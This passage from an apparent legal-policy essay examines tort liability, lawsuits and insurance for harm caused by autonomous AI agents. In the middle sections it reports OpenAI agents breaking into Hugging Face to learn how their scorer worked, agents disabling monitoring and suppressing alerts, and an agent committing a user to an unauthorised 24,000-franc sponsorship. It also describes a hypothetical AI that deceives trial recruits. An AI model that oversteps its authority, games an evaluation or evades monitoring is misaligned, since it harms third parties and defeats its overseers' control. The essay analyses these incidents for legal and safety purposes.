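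Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin are more concerned with torts that depend on a person's state of mind. They describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. Fraud requires intent, so a company could escape liability by replacing a salesman who lies to customers with a program that makes the same false claims. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this by judging an AI agent's behaviour against an objective standard and holding the people and companies that use it responsible.

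Ramakrishnan disagrees that AI agents lack intentions. He thinks an agent that can pursue ends in the service of its goals has intentions in the sense that matters to tort law, whether or not it is conscious. If a model hired a hitman, he would find it easy enough to call that an intentional tort. On either view, a court could treat an agent's entering a network with someone else's password as a deliberate intrusion, just as if a person had done it.

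Vicarious liability would also fill some gaps in negligence law. Ramakrishnan counts this as an advantage, since someone defrauded or wrongly imprisoned by a model could recover without a new duty of care. He still prefers to extend negligence, because agents may leave their assigned task, people other than the developer may have contributed to the harm, and it is hard to decide when a model's conduct counts as careless.

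### Agents that leave their task

In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a party, and while browsing, the agent defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. Ramakrishnan thinks a court would have to strain the doctrine considerably to hold the user or developer liable, because the fraud had nothing to do with the party. If the fraud had helped the agent buy the supplies, a court could plausibly say the agent had been doing its job.

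Lawyers call an employee's departure from her work a "frolic" if it is serious and a "detour" if it is minor. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) applies this distinction to agents that change their own intermediate goals without checking with anyone. Courts would use the record of the agent's actions to find the point at which it left the authorised task. Yao discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to approach people connected with the event, but it is arguable whether that authority covered a large payment.

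The scope of an agent's task could matter as much after an internal accident. The agent that switched off the substation was trying to reduce the electricity bill, as its developer had asked, so its conduct resembles the bus driver's. If it had done so for a project of its own, the developer could call that a frolic. OpenAI's agents are harder to classify. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so they were pursuing the high score their task rewarded. But OpenAI wanted an honest measurement of their abilities, which cheating would have prevented.

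Applied literally, the employment rule gives a developer a better defence the further its agent strays from its instructions, even though straying is the main danger. For such cases Yao also relies on strict products liability, but that is generally unavailable if the developer never sold or distributed the agent. Courts could instead treat everything an agent does as within the scope of its work, since an agent has no private life. That would make the developer strictly liable for any tortious act by an agent under its control, and Ramakrishnan regards such a broad reading as unprecedented.

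Even this reading would not help the victims in the theft case. Ramakrishnan explains that a model no longer acts on the developer's behalf once it has left the developer's control. He compares the developer to a charity that gives a young man job training. The charity isn't vicariously liable if the man later commits a tort while working for someone else.

Other companies may also share the blame. Ramakrishnan imagines a testing firm that does its work extremely badly, a supplier of poor training data, and a cloud company that ignores strong evidence that a customer's model is dangerous. None of them is plausibly the agent's employer, but each may deserve to pay damages. Anthropic's incidents, which happened in a contractor's test environment, could raise a similar difficulty. A court using the employment model might have to decide whether the models were working for Anthropic, the contractor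 or both, whereas in a negligence suit it could ask what each company should have done.

### What a reasonable AI would do

If the agent had permission to adjust the substation and caused the blackout by mistake, its conduct did not resemble an intentional tort. To hold the developer vicariously liable, the family would have to show that the agent was negligent, and the court would have to decide how a reasonable AI would behave.

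One approach, which Ramakrishnan associates with Diamantis and others, treats a model as negligent if its error rate is higher than a suitable statistical baseline. A court might compare a diagnostic model with competent doctors, or a driverless car with human drivers. Ryan Abbott adds that once AI is safer than people and practical to use in their place, its performance should also set the standard for human beings.

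Comparing a model's performance with people's becomes circular if those people rely on the same model. In Ramakrishnan's example, nearly all competent doctors use one model to diagnose an illness, and it makes a mistake that injures a patient. The model can't perform worse than the doctors because their error rate is largely the model's error rate. The family would have the same problem if grid operators adopted the developer's agent to control their substations.

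A general-purpose model may also have no natural comparison group. Ramakrishnan imagines a household assistant that malfunctions and burns down the house it runs. A court could compare it with models of the same design, models that use the same amount of computing power, or complete systems that include the software around a model. He sees no principled way to choose among them. An unreleased model might be even harder to compare, because it may be the first of its kind.

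Mistakes are easier to judge in narrow tasks, such as switching substations on and off. Engineers have done this for decades, so an expert could estimate how often competent people make a particular mistake. But an error rate doesn't show whether one decision was unreasonable. A surgeon with an excellent record is still liable if she carelessly operates on the wrong leg, and an agent with a better record than any human engineer might still make an inexcusable mistake.

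Asking whether the model was reasonable can also direct attention away from the developer. Ramakrishnan describes a chatbot that wrongly tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. A court might call the chatbot negligent if it invented the answer, but it may have behaved reasonably if it took the answer from a faulty database that its developer supplied. The user is equally ill in both cases, and the developer may have been equally careless. An internal agent might likewise cause a blackout because staff gave it an outdated map of the grid. A vicarious claim could fail because the agent had no reason to doubt the map, but the claim that the staff were careless would remain.

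He adds that vicarious liability could distort a developer's choice of precautions. A developer might prevent misuse of a hacking model by training it to refuse suspicious requests or by checking users' identities. If the developer is liable for the model's "negligence", it has a reason to prefer training, even when identity checks would prevent more harm. This objection is weaker for an internal agent, because cutting the agent off from outside networks prevents the intrusion, leaving no tort to attribute to the developer.

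### California's bar on the autonomy defence

California has dealt with part of the problem by statute. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The section doesn't require a sale, so it should cover an agent that a developer uses only inside the company.

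The section removes one defence but doesn't make the agent's act the developer's own. In the internal-agent case, the developer could still argue that:

- the agent didn't cause the blackout
- the developer took reasonable care
- nobody could have foreseen harm of this type
- another person or company was partly or wholly to blame.

The family would still have to prove every element of negligence. In the theft case, the developer could still argue that the thief's crime was the legal cause of the deaths, because blaming the thief is different from blaming the AI.

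Yao reads the statute similarly. It stops a company from using an agent's autonomy as a complete excuse, but doesn't specify how to divide responsibility between the agent's user and its developer. That division is simpler after an internal accident, since one company is usually both.

Foreseeability will cause more trouble, because a developer that says nobody could have predicted its agent's behaviour is making an argument very close to the one the statute forbids. The section will achieve little if courts allow that argument freely, but if they exclude all evidence that the agent was unpredictable, they will come close to strict liability, which the section doesn't mention. A court could instead let the developer show what a reasonable company would have expected, but refuse to treat the agent's own choice as breaking the chain of causation.

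### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit based in New York, relied on section 1714.46 when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct and violated the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, California's main computer-crime law. It alleges that OpenAI entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, took or used data from them and introduced a "computer contaminant". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

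The computer-crime law also lets the owner of a computer or data sue for losses caused by a violation. The owner can recover the reasonable cost of finding out whether an intruder altered or deleted anything, a cost that negligence law often doesn't cover. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act gives victims a similar right in some cases, but it generally requires intentional access and excludes claims for negligently designed software. So if a victim of an AI intrusion can prove the necessary state of mind, she has a better remedy under these laws than in negligence.

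Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff, but it indicated that it would not sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and he had asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, decided to sue after Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

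As far as LASST knows, no AI agent has hacked it, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice for violating another law. LASST is seeking a court order and no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

### Whether OpenAI acted knowingly

The computer-crime claim requires proof that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that the agents themselves knowingly entered Hugging Face without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

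The claim about employees is hard to prove from the known facts. Under California's Penal Code, a person acts knowingly if she knows the relevant facts, even if she doesn't know that her conduct is illegal. OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service, but according to the company, nobody there detected the break-in while it was happening.

Willful blindness is a way of proving knowledge against someone who chose not to look. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that it requires a defendant to believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. OpenAI's staff investigated the alarms and repaired the weaknesses they found, which looks more like carelessness than deliberate avoidance. LASST also relies on OpenAI's decisions to turn off its cyber safeguards and to give the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.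 Those decisions are good evidence that OpenAI was running a dangerous test, but weaker evidence that anyone knew the agents would enter a stranger's computers.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread across the early internet much faster than he had planned and crashed many computers. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. Morris had intended the worm to enter computers without permission, and the government didn't have to prove that he also intended the damage. OpenAI also set a program loose and lost control of it, but the intent to enter other people's machines is missing, because OpenAI wanted its agents to attack practice targets inside the test.

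LASST's claim about the agents' own knowledge avoids this problem but raises the question of whether an agent's knowledge counts as its developer's. Courts ordinarily treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work. If they did the same for AI agents, an agent's written reasoning could prove the company's knowledge. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, no employee knowingly caused an intrusion, but Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that its target was real. Anthropic would have acted knowingly only if the model's knowledge counted as the company's. Whitmer believes the computer-crime law also covers incidents at companies other than OpenAI.

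Judges may hesitate to accept an AI agent's knowledge as enough in a civil suit, because the same phrase also defines a crime. A prosecutor could then use the agent's knowledge to convict a company whose employees knew nothing. A court could avoid this by limiting the rule to civil cases, but it would then have to give the phrase two meanings.

Section 1714.46 probably doesn't solve the problem either. LASST must prove knowledge, so OpenAI can deny that anyone at the company knew without arguing that the agents acted by themselves, which is the defence the section forbids. LASST could reply that this is the same defence in different words, since OpenAI's ignorance is an excuse only if the agents' acts were not its own.

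OpenAI's public statements could help either side. After the attack, it warned that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The warning fits OpenAI's position that no employee knowingly entered Hugging Face. But after another accident, it would make it less believable that OpenAI didn't know of the risk, especially if the company had ignored alarms or left an agent unmonitored.

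If LASST can't prove knowledge, it can still rely on its claim that OpenAI unfairly makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unfair practices as well as unlawful ones. California courts have no single test of unfairness. Under one test, they weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. This resembles the test for negligence and doesn't require anyone to have known about a particular intrusion.

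### Whether LASST may sue

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. LASST alleges that it diverted staff and money from its normal activities "to educate regulators, civil society, and the public" about the attack (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*).

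The best precedent for LASST is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The staff of a doctors' association had spent at least 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The California Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it spends resources, apart from the cost of the lawsuit, to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission.

OpenAI can argue that educating people about dangerous technology is LASST's ordinary work, so the attack changed only the subject of that work. LASST will need records of what it gave up and when, and it will have to separate its public education from its preparations to sue. The doctors' association was responding to a policy that affected its own members, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked a company with no apparent connection to LASST. A judge could reasonably decide this either way.

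In September 2025, a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed a similar suit by an individual AI safety advocate, who wanted to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. The judge found that the advocate lacked standing but let him amend four of his five claims, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Federal courts apply a constitutional rule on standing that doesn't bind California's courts, which helps explain why LASST chose a state court. The US Supreme Court also said in 2024 that an organisation can't create standing in federal court simply by spending money to oppose what a defendant does.

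Standing could also affect whether section 1714.46 applies, because the section covers cases where AI allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". If a judge decided that LASST had suffered no harm of its own, the section's bar on the autonomy defence might not apply, even though the agents harmed Hugging Face.

### Suits by state governments

State attorneys general can bring consumer-protection suits without having lost money themselves. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, before the Hugging Face attack, partly under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the suit alleges that ChatGPT was marketed as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and instructed children who were considering suicide.

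On September 28 he asked for a temporary injunction, citing the hacks by OpenAI's agents. He wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. His other requests, according to the National Law Review, include barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from giving it false human attributes.

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* deals much more directly with accidents outside product use. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from experimental models, that it broke its own internal policies, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He also claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as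 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were not necessarily all attacks on outsiders.

| Plaintiff | Main legal theories | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|
| LASST | Computer crime and unfair practices, both under the Unfair Competition Law | An order against unauthorised access and unfair practices; no damages |
| Florida | Deceptive practices and public nuisance, among others | Limits on developing new models and on marketing and offering ChatGPT |
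| California | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Changes to testing, surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant |

A public nuisance is conduct that interferes with the safety or rights of a whole community. California argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone with an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value. This claim depends mainly on what OpenAI's managers and engineers did, so the state may not need to attribute the agents' acts or knowledge to the company. That makes the nuisance claim less vulnerable than LASST's computer-crime claim. OpenAI can reply that a few intrusions, however serious, didn't interfere with the public as a whole.

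OpenAI's spokesman said that California singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This is a weak legal defence, because a whole industry can be careless. He also pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on California's claims.

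### What an injunction could do

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys can face fines for contempt. Unlike damages, which come after an accident, an injunction can protect strangers beforehand, a considerable advantage when the next accident could kill people.

Courts grant injunctions to prevent future harm, so the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI's agents are likely to break out again. LASST cites attacks on RubyGems, a software registry, and on Australian government websites. California can add the losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted. According to the Associated Press, the state also relies on OpenAI's report that agents used inside the company had disabled monitoring and suppressed its alerts. OpenAI will answer that it has isolated its tests, improved its monitoring and paused some training. A judge may doubt that voluntary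 changes will last, but they weaken the case for an urgent order.

LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. OpenAI could obey that order and still have an accident, because staff who fail to notice an escape haven't knowingly caused the access. LASST also asks the court to forbid unfair business practices, but engineers could learn little from such a general order about which tests they may run.

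Florida's request is more specific about development but does not specify who would approve the guardrails or by what standard. It also goes well beyond the marketing of ChatGPT, and a Florida judge may be reluctant to control research that happens mostly in California. The attorney general would need to connect that research to a danger in Florida.

A narrower order would be easier to enforce. A judge could require OpenAI to keep hacking tests off the open internet, monitor every agent that has tools, and stop a test when staff can't quickly explain a serious alarm. OpenAI says it has already adopted measures like these, so complying should require few changes, but the company could no longer abandon them when it was in a hurry. The judge would not have to decide whether the agents' acts were OpenAI's own, because the order would apply to decisions that people at the company make.

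## Harm greater than the developer can pay

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Even the richest developer would be judgment-proof after a large enough accident. If an AI agent caused $1 trillion of harm and its developer had $150 billion in assets, the victims would recover at most 15 cents from the developer for each dollar they had lost.

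The shortfall also makes accidents more likely. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he loses everything either way. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, and spend too little on running it safely.

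A developer's market value can overstate what it could pay, because it includes profits investors expect that a catastrophe might wipe out. The developer could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes, but sparingly, make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes (piercing the corporate veil). Shavell thinks such liability can reduce risk if the parent has money at stake and controls what the subsidiary does.

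### One precaution under two rules

Suppose a $1 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so failing to take it would be negligent under the Hand formula.

A developer with $150 billion would still leave out the $1 billion precaution under strict liability. Without the precaution, the developer has a 1 per cent chance of losing $150 billion, an expected payment of $1.5 billion. The precaution would halve that, saving the developer only $0.75 billion.

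Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the accident happens. The developer therefore takes the precaution, because doing so removes its whole expected payment of $1.5 billion. The table shows the same calculation for a poorer and a richer company.

| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it take the $1 billion precaution? |
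|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion | Under neither rule |
| $150 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion | Only under negligence |
| $300 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | Under both rules |

Negligence leads to more care than strict liability only if the developer has between $100 billion and $200 billion in assets. A poorer developer skips the precaution under both rules, and a richer one takes it under both.

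Ramakrishnan uses a different example to argue for negligence. A developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 per cent risk of an accident. An accident would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the other, which is more profitable. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, because either accident would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful.

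His example is about the size of the accident, while the precaution in the table reduces its probability. Strict liability gives a judgment-proof company some reason to make bankruptcy less likely, but no reason to make a bankrupting accident smaller. This matters for internal agents because many precautions, such as limiting how many networks an agent can reach, mainly reduce the damage it could do.

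Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from bankruptcy. They can't make that argument under strict liability, and he fears that decisions would then pass to businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to the risk.

He is less clear than Shavell about how little this helps when a company has few assets. In his example of three safety programmes for a possible $200 billion accident, the best programme costs $200 million and is the only reasonable choice. The developer has $5 billion, and he says that negligence gives it a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes. But the basic programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1 per cent chance of losing the $5 billion, so its total expected cost is $60 million. The best programme would cost more than three times as much, even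 if it guaranteed that the company would never be liable. The developer might choose the middle programme, at $50 million, if it thought a court would probably accept that as reasonable care. Negligence would lead it to choose the best one only if it had more than $30 billion.

### What the advantage of negligence depends on

These calculations assume that courts judge care correctly, but hindsight bias may lead juries to blame a careful company after a disaster. If juries always found a careless company liable but sometimes wrongly blamed a careful one too, the developer with $150 billion would still take the precaution unless it expected to be wrongly blamed more than two-thirds of the time. The advantage of negligence is therefore fairly resistant to such errors.

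The calculation also assumes that a careless developer pays for every accident, including those the precaution would not have prevented. This assumption is less secure, because the law officially requires the carelessness to have caused the harm, a point that Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014), in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, credit to Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan. If courts could tell exactly which accidents the precaution would have prevented, the careless developer would expect to pay 0.5 per cent of $150 billion, or $0.75 billion. Taking the precaution would save it that amount, the same as under strict liability, so it would skip the precaution.

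Usually nobody can tell whether a precaution would have prevented a particular accident. Suppose it would have prevented exactly half of all such accidents, which falls just short of "more likely than not". If courts applied that standard strictly, the developer would have no legal reason to take the precaution.

Stremitzer and Tabbach note that courts often award full damages once a plaintiff shows that carelessness increased the risk, as in the Zuchowicz case about an excessive dose. They prefer proportional liability, which works like the lost-chance awards that Herbosch suggests. In this example, the careless developer would owe half of $1 trillion. Either amount would bankrupt it, so its incentive to take the precaution would be as strong as under full liability. Proportional liability also reduces the pressure to overspend on safety when courts demand too much care.

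Other assumptions can also change how strict liability compares with negligence. Shavell's 1986 model treats care as effort, not spending. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability produces more of it than negligence does, because a company that goes bankrupt would have lost that money to its victims anyway, so care effectively costs it less. The effect is tiny when accidents are rare, and it would not change any of the decisions in the table. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, also concludes that negligence may lead to less care than strict liability under more realistic assumptions.

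Neither rule does much to stop a project that is too dangerous to run at all. Suppose the project would earn the developer $2 billion. Under negligence, the developer spends $1 billion on the precaution, expects to pay no damages and goes ahead, still causing $5 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, it skips the precaution, expects to pay $1.5 billion in damages and also goes ahead, causing $10 billion of expected harm. Strict liability would stop the project if it earned only $1.2 billion, while negligence would still allow it. The argument that strict liability makes companies weigh the full cost of a dangerous activity is therefore much weaker when they can't pay that cost.

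### Punitive damages after a near miss

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He would therefore have courts charge developers for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part, and some suffer serious side effects. Those who are hurt can sue for their injuries. But the incident also shows that the system will pursue its task in ways nobody intended, and a system better at deception might have hidden this tendency until it could do far more damage. Weil would also make the company pay punitive damages for risking that larger catastrophe.

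He gives a formula for each plaintiff's award in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. CP is the compensation due to this plaintiff, and CT is the total compensable harm that the defendant's conduct was expected to cause. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's type of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average of this measure over all compensable injuries.

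Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 billion. It also carries a 10 per cent chance of a smaller accident that injures one plaintiff and causes $100 million of harm, so the expected compensable harm is $10 million. With only one type of injury, the last fraction equals 1, and the punitive award is $10 billion × ($100 million ÷ $10 million), or $100 billion, which is 1,000 times the compensation. The developer has a 10 per cent chance of paying that award, so its expected payment is $10 billion, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe.

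Weil's explanation of CT is not entirely consistent. He first defines it as expected harm, but later describes estimating it as finding out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. The later description would make CT $100 million and the award only $10 billion. The developer would then expect to pay $1 billion for creating $10 billion of expected harm, so only the first definition achieves Weil's aim.

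The larger award would fix the incentive in the earlier example. The $1 billion precaution would halve the expected catastrophic loss and therefore halve the punitive award to $50 billion. Even if the smaller accident remained as likely, the developer's expected punitive payment would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, so a developer with $150 billion would take the precaution. A developer with only $50 billion would not, because it would lose everything under either award.

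Weil accepts that his remedy depends on having enough smaller accidents as warnings. If there were 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten, the limit would be ten times that loss. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the catastrophic risk. Weil concedes this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and answers that the damages formula should give heavy weight to how closely the injury is linked to the catastrophe. That would lead to larger awards for the accidents that reveal the most about the catastrophic risk, but it can't help if a dangerous model causes no smaller accidents before a disaster.

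Some of Weil's warnings may not lead to a successful lawsuit. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like one of these warnings, because OpenAI's agents revealed a dangerous tendency without hurting anyone, but Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue. Negligence law also often doesn't cover the cost of investigating an intrusion, and courts generally can't award punitive damages without an underlying claim. To make up for such warnings, courts would have to award larger damages in the lawsuits that succeed.

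A jury would also have to estimate the catastrophic risk as it appeared when the developer trained or deployed the model. Weil suggests that evaluators could list the routes to disaster and estimate, for each one, how likely the model was to be capable of it and how likely a capable model was to take it. Adding up the expected harm from each route gives a minimum, because evaluators will miss some routes. Two honest experts might still disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred, and the award would vary by the same factor.

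### Constitutional limits on the award

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that had refused in bad faith to settle claims against a customer. The compensation was $1 million. The court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, and that when the compensation is substantial, an equal amount of punitive damages may be the most the Constitution allows.

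Nine times $100 million is $900 million, less than 1 per cent of the award Weil's formula requires. If the smaller accident has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay $90 million in punitive damages for creating $10 billion of expected catastrophic harm.

*State Farm* allows a ratio above this limit when an especially bad act causes little economic loss. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in compensation, a ratio of more than 500 to 1, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more. Weil could similarly compare the award with the harm the developer risked. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not parties to the case, a group that would include nearly everyone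 a catastrophe would kill.

Weil's formula also doesn't depend on how badly the developer behaved. Ramakrishnan notes that punitive damages usually require an evil motive or reckless indifference to other people's rights. A developer that was merely careless, or had taken every known precaution, would ordinarily owe none. Applying the formula would therefore require a change in state law as well as a more permissive reading of the Constitution. Charging developers before any accident would avoid the rules on punitive damages, and compulsory insurance is the most familiar way to do this.

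### How compulsory insurance changes the incentive

Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. Shavell explains that if a person with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses that victims would otherwise have borne.

A law can require liability insurance as a condition of engaging in an activity. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone who has $100,000 in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of about $5,000 and may decide that the activity isn't worth it.

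Whether insurance also makes the developer more careful depends on whether the insurer can verify its precautions. Suppose the law required the developer in the earlier example to carry $300 billion of cover. An insurer that could verify the $1 billion precaution would charge about $1.5 billion if the developer took it and $3 billion if it didn't, so the developer would take the precaution. An insurer that couldn't verify it would charge the same either way. The developer would then save nothing by being careful, and the policy would protect assets it might otherwise have lost, so it could become less careful than it was without insurance.

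If insurers can't observe how careful a company is, Shavell thinks a minimum asset requirement may work better than compulsory insurance, because the company's own money remains at stake. Such a rule would exclude some companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst accident. He calculates that the best minimum is below the full potential harm. Requiring a company to hold enough assets to cover a $1 trillion accident would in practice ban the activity.

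### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main American example of insurance for accidents that could ruin the company responsible. Congress passed it because companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations without a limit on their liability, and insurers would not sell them enough cover. The government originally promised to pay up to $500 million in damages on top of $60 million of private insurance. Industry contributions have since replaced that promise for commercial reactors.

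The money now comes in two layers. The amounts reflect increases made by regulators and insurers in 2023 and 2024.

- Each large nuclear site carries $500 million of private liability insurance.
- If an accident costs more, the operators of about 95 reactors all contribute, wherever the accident happened. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments, and may owe a further 5 per cent.

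Together the layers provide roughly $16 billion, and liability is capped at that amount. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims if the money runs out, but it has not guaranteed any particular sum.

The operator's cover pays even if a supplier or contractor was legally responsible, so victims don't have to identify the right defendant. After an accident that regulators classify as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the companies must also give up the defence that they were not at fault. Regulators have never used that classification, even for the Three Mile Island accident, which led insurers to pay about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

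Weil rejects this approach for AI. He thinks capping liability makes sense if the main goal is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. He also points out that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so regulation can require the precautions that capped liability does not encourage. Nobody has comparable rules for frontier AI models.

### Trout's proposal for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear liability system to AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance. Because the proposal includes near misses, it could cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in if lawmakers set the criteria broadly enough.

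Trout answers the objection to liability caps by noting that a company's assets already limit what it can pay. A cap well above those assets, backed by insurance, would increase the money at stake. He doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly reduce AI development.

On the figures used here, $200 billion of cover would be barely enough to justify the $1 billion precaution. The precaution would reduce a fair premium from $2 billion to $1 billion, saving exactly what it costs. With the $16 billion available under the nuclear system, it would save only $80 million. Cheaper or more effective precautions would still be worthwhile, but a system as small as the nuclear one would give developers too little financial incentive to take many reasonable ones.

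Insurance may help for other reasons. Trout argues that the developers who race ahead are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay now for uncertain future losses, at a price someone else calculates. Insurers can also inspect the companies they cover. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides liability cover to nuclear plants, sends specialised engineers to inspect them and recommend changes. The industry-run Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also inspects plants. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

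Ordinary insurers often hesitate to pay for safety research or give detailed advice, because competitors can copy it and customers may leave. Trout expects this problem to matter less for catastrophic AI risks, where insurers would have to pool their money and developers would have to buy cover. But an insurance pool can misjudge a risk with no historical record. Trout presents insurance as a supplement to regulation, not a replacement.

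One proposal is for the government to cover losses that private insurers can't. Since 2002, the US federal terrorism insurance programme has committed to sharing insurers' losses from large attacks. A similar programme for AI could pay victims more than any developer could. But if the government didn't charge developers according to the risks they created, it would be subsidising those risks, and careless companies would gain the most.

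### What insurers currently offer

The insurance market is moving slowly towards explicit AI cover. Trade journalists use the term "silent AI" for AI risks that a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, cites an estimate that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI is silent. For example, a doctor's malpractice policy may cover a mistake she made with an AI system because nobody thought to exclude it.

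Some insurers have begun to specify whether their policies cover losses from AI. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policies. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, for losses that businesses suffer when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

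Anat Lior, who favours strict liability and advises an insurer, told Douglas she doubts that insurers will exclude AI as broadly as they once excluded cyber risks, because AI has so many uses. She expects them to rewrite their policies only after a large loss. Neither the old policies nor the new ones were designed for a developer whose agent might shut down a power grid. A policy that covers an underperforming tool protects the business using it but doesn't protect third parties on another network.

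### Insuring internal deployment

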